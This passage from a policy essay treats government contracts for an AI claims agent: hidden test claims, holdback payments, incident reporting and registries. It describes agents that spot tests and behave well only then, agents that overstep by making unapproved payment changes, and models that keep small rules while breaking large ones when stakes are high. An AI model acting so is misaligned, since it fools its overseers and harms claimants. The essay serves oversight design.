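The right to these logs has to be in the contract from the start. In Barcelona, the supplier did not give the employment agency or the auditor its matching rules or the results of any internal fairness tests. Nobody had recorded which candidates the software left out of its search results, so the auditor could not check whether those omissions were fair.

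The supplier should also have to hand over every test result, including failures. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study that found only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to post them.

A central body should assign the tester at random and pay it from a common fund, as in the Gujarat reforms. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and that no audit firm should depend heavily on one client. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could repeat an audit and withdraw a firm's accreditation. The main obstacle is a shortage of staff. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the leading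 models, so random assignment might at first mean choosing between two or three firms.

### Hidden tests in ordinary work

The tester can mix invented claims into the agent's normal workload. Some would tempt it to break a rule. For example, a claim might involve an obviously wrong payment when no clerk is free to approve the correction. The payment system would block payment on these claims, but nothing the agent can read should mark them as tests.

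About 510 hidden claims over two years, or five a week, would be enough to start with. The tester could build them from closed cases, changing the personal details but keeping the usual misspellings and missing documents. This should make the tests harder to recognise, though today's most capable models often suspect a test anyway. The supplier should know that there are hidden tests, but not when they happen or what they contain.

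### Incident reports and a shared registry

Hidden tests cover only the situations a tester has imagined, so the agency should also have staff re-examine a random sample of real claims, and require the supplier to report incidents.

If every reported incident costs the supplier money, the supplier will report fewer incidents. The contract could instead let the supplier keep its full payment when it reports a violation within seven days and corrects the cause. A violation that the agency discovers first would count against the supplier. This rule needs a limit on repeated reports of the same fault, because a supplier that keeps reporting a fault has not fixed it.

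Other buyers of the same agent also need to know about these incidents. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) proposes a national registry of clinical AI that would record each system's intended use, validation data, performance for different patient groups, known limits and updates. Medicare or Medicaid would pay for a system's use only if it was in the registry, passed a yearly revalidation and stayed under monitoring. The paper describes this as a "near-term reform rather than current practice".

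Joining a registry is only paperwork, and a supplier could fill in its entry as vaguely as many suppliers fill in the FactSheet. The yearly revalidation would do more for safety if someone other than the supplier carries it out. A registry could also record faults from many buyers, which model cards did not do. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 claims, a small agency with 5,000 claims a year will probably see no cases that year, while 20 agencies of that size should see about ten between them.

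### What triggers a new test

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse when a system changes materially, but acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

For this contract, the agency could sort changes by type:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or a new permission | Full retest before the agent handles real claims |
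| New instructions or software tools | Automatic rerun of a standard set of tests, old version against new |
| Urgent security fix | Install at once, test within a week |
| No declared change for six months | Rerun the standard tests anyway |

The last row guards against many small changes that add up, and against a model developer that alters a hosted model without telling the supplier. The GSA clause allows notice of some changes to come up to seven days afterward. That would be too late for a new model or permission, because an agent could process almost 10,000 claims in a week.

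### Sizing the holdback

A holdback is the part of the price that the agency pays only after later checks show that the agent still meets the requirement. Suppose real safety work costs the supplier $0.8 million and convincing paperwork costs $0.1 million. Later checks catch a faker 40% of the time and wrongly fail an honest supplier 5% of the time. With a holdback of *H* million dollars, the expected costs are:

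Honest supplier: 0.8 + 0.05*H*

Faker: 0.1 + 0.40*H*

Honest work costs no more than faking when 0.35*H* ≥ 0.7, so the holdback must be at least 0.7/0.35 = $2 million, or 20% of the price.

If a single violation means failure, an agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 claims would have roughly a 40% chance of failing on the 510 hidden claims. For an agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 claims, the chance would be roughly 5%.

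Suppose the faker's agent recognises about two-thirds of the tests and behaves well in those. The chance of catching it falls to 15%. The honest supplier's agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, so it still fails 5% of the time. The gap between the two failure rates is then 10 percentage points, so the holdback has to rise to $0.7 million / 0.10 = $7 million.

| Chance of catching a faker | Smallest holdback that works | Share of the price |
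|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.0 million | 20% |
| 25% | $3.5 million | 35% |
| 15% | $7.0 million | 70% |
| 12% | $10.0 million | 100% |

Below 12%, even a penalty equal to the whole price is too small. At 5%, the checks fail honest suppliers as often as fakers, so no penalty would help.

Few suppliers could wait two years for 70% of their money, so it is better to improve the checks. If the tester ran 2,000 hidden claims instead of 510, a holdback of about $2.4 million would be enough, even if the agent recognised two-thirds of them. But an honest supplier would then fail 18% of the time and lose over $400,000 on average. The agency could reduce that loss by investigating each failure to see whether the supplier had been careful but had one bad result, or had never done the work.

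A fine for proven fraud is another way to close the gap, because it falls only on fakers. With detection at 15% and a holdback of $2 million, an extra fine of $3.3 million would make faking cost as much as honest work. This assumes the agency can prove fraud every time it catches a faker, but often it couldn't.

The agency also has to decide whether the condition is worth its cost. If the supplier passes on the $0.8 million for safety work and the tests cost another $0.5 million, the agency pays $1.3 million more. Over a million claims, the safer agent would commit 100 violations instead of 1,000, so each violation prevented would cost about $1,400. That is worth paying to keep a family from wrongly losing its income, but not to prevent a brief look at the wrong file.

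### Payment by results in Germany and Medicare

Two public health payers have recently tied part of a payment to later results. Neither has outcome data yet, but their rules show some of the difficulties.

German health insurers have paid for approved health apps since 2020. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) reports that, from January 2026, the law requires at least 20% of each app's payment to depend on its performance. App makers must report how much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they say they feel. The first data, for the second half of 2026, are due by 15 April 2027. But the app makers' association says performance-based pay applies only from 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026).

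Insurers and app makers both want to abolish the scheme. They argue in a joint letter that voluntary patient surveys will produce distorted data and a lot of bureaucracy (GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of public health insurers, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V*, 2025). The complaint about bureaucracy looks exaggerated, since the health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) estimated in a draft that collecting and sending the data would cost the whole industry €57,000 a year, or about €1,000 per app. The complaint about the data is stronger, because patients who like an app are probably more likely to answer, and an app maker can increase use with reminders that don't improve anyone's health.

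The scheme also does little to reward safe AI. App makers whose products contain AI must state whether the EU's AI Act applies to them, but Covington notes that the regulator presumes an app is safe if it has the usual European mark for medical devices.

Germany's older rules for new apps show more clearly why withholding money until the end is easier than recovering it later. An app maker can set its own price for the first year, and a negotiated price then replaces it. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026) reports that makers' own prices averaged €544 and negotiated prices €227. When an app is on trial, the negotiated price often arrives late and applies retroactively, so the insurers have to ask for money back. They have advanced €63 million in this way since 2020, and some app makers have become insolvent before repaying.

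In July 2026, US Medicare began ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year programme to pay for technology-supported care of chronic conditions (CMS, 2025). CMS withholds part of the payment until it sees the results. ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* explains that a patient counts as a success if the provider reports every required measure on time and the patient either reaches a target, such as a blood pressure level, or improves by a meaningful amount within 12 months. For full payment in 2026–2027, at least half of a provider's patients must meet all their targets. The required share rises each year, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*.

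CMS also cuts the payment if too many patients get the same kind of care elsewhere at Medicare's expense, as Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* describes. This stops a provider from collecting the fee while other doctors do the work. A similar rule for the benefits agent would count the hours clerks spend correcting its mistakes.

Blood pressure is harder to distort than a satisfaction survey, but providers could still favour patients who are likely to meet their targets. Final data can also arrive up to 425 days after a patient joins, so reports on the first patients may not be complete until the end of August 2027.

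### Small suppliers and insurance

A $2 million holdback could ruin a small company, while a large one would find it a nuisance. If a small supplier borrows at 10% a year, waiting two years for the money costs it $400,000, half the cost of the safety work. Since governments usually borrow at lower rates, the agency can put the holdback in a separate account and pay interest on it.

Releasing half of the holdback after the first year would also help, but it weakens the deterrent because a faker caught in the second year has less to lose. If the checks are equally likely to catch a faker in either year, the total holdback has to rise from $2 million to about $2.7 million to keep the same deterrent.

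Holdbacks work badly for small contracts. Safety work costs much the same for a $1 million contract as for a $10 million one, so a $1 million contract would still need a $2 million holdback, which is more than the contract is worth. Agencies could solve this by buying together. Ten agencies with $1 million each could share one set of tests and one holdback.

Changaris and Niameh worry that uniform requirements would keep poorer clinics from using AI. They suggest phased audits and shared resources, while keeping core protections such as review by a clinician. The benefits agency could likewise pay for a small supplier's tests and give it practice cases, but it should test the supplier's agent as thoroughly as any other, because wrongly losing a payment harms a claimant just as much when the supplier is small.

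A small supplier may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require the leading AI companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would pay for harm far larger than the holdback and have its own reason to check the supplier. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* also predicts that insurance will work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

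### An end date

The condition should lapse on a fixed date unless an independent evaluation shows that it works. To keep suppliers willing to invest, the date should be at least four or five years away, and contracts already signed should keep their terms.

The agency has to plan the evaluation from the start. A government with 40 similar contracts could choose 20 at random to have a holdback and run the same hidden tests on all 40. With 510 tests per contract, each group would have 10,200. If agents broke a rule once in 1,000 claims without a holdback and once in 10,000 with one, the evaluator would expect about ten violations in the group without holdbacks and one in the group with them. Detecting a smaller effect would take more tests. The agents would also have to be unable to recognise the tests.

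Germany's experience suggests that time limits can remove products that don't show a benefit. Of the 60 apps that entered on a trial basis by the end of 2025, 34 were later accepted permanently, 16 were removed because they could not show a benefit, and ten were still on trial. But GKV-Spitzenverband complains that some stayed beyond the 24-month limit, partly because of lawsuits, and that insurers had to keep paying the prices the makers had set. A condition should therefore end automatically unless someone renews it.

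### What purchasing can't reach

Some harms are too rare or too slow to base payment on. Suppose that neglecting safety raises the chance of a disaster during the contract from 1% to 5%. If the supplier lost its holdback only after a disaster, the holdback would have to be $0.7 million/0.04 = $17.5 million, more than the whole contract. The design partly avoids this by tying payment to small violations that happen more often, such as an unapproved change to a payment. That works if a model that breaks small rules is also more likely to cause a disaster, but not if a model follows the small rules and breaks a large one only when the opportunity is valuable enough. For catastrophic risks, governments need rules that apply before anyone deploys the model.

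Suppliers may also refuse the terms, because a $10 million contract matters little to the developer of the underlying model. The design makes refusal less likely because it covers the cost of the tests and changes only the version that the agency uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, and the agency could do the same. If every capable developer still refuses, the agency has to go without the agent or waive its condition. A law that covered every developer above a certain size would remove that choice, although *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such a mandate could burden developers more than the safety gains would justify.

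Political capture is harder to prevent. Officials could rewrite the rules to favour a friendly company, or to punish one whose safeguards they dislike. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting the body that oversees auditors by letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, funding it from several sources and giving many board seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. The agency could also publish its rules and have an independent reviewer check the secret test questions. These measures would make capture more visible and probably slower, but a determined government could still abandon them. Direct regulation has the same weakness, though a statute is usually harder to change than a purchasing policy.

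Purchasing is least useful against risks from models that a company uses only internally. A developer might use its strongest model to write code and train the next model long before selling anything based on it, and tests of the benefits agent would not reveal this use. A buyer could demand an audit of the whole company, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits should cover internal use, but such a demand would reach only developers that want public contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* names Safe Superintelligence as a developer that may not prioritise selling to outsiders. To reach such companies, a government would have to attach safety duties to the development or internal use of a powerful model, whether or not anyone buys it.
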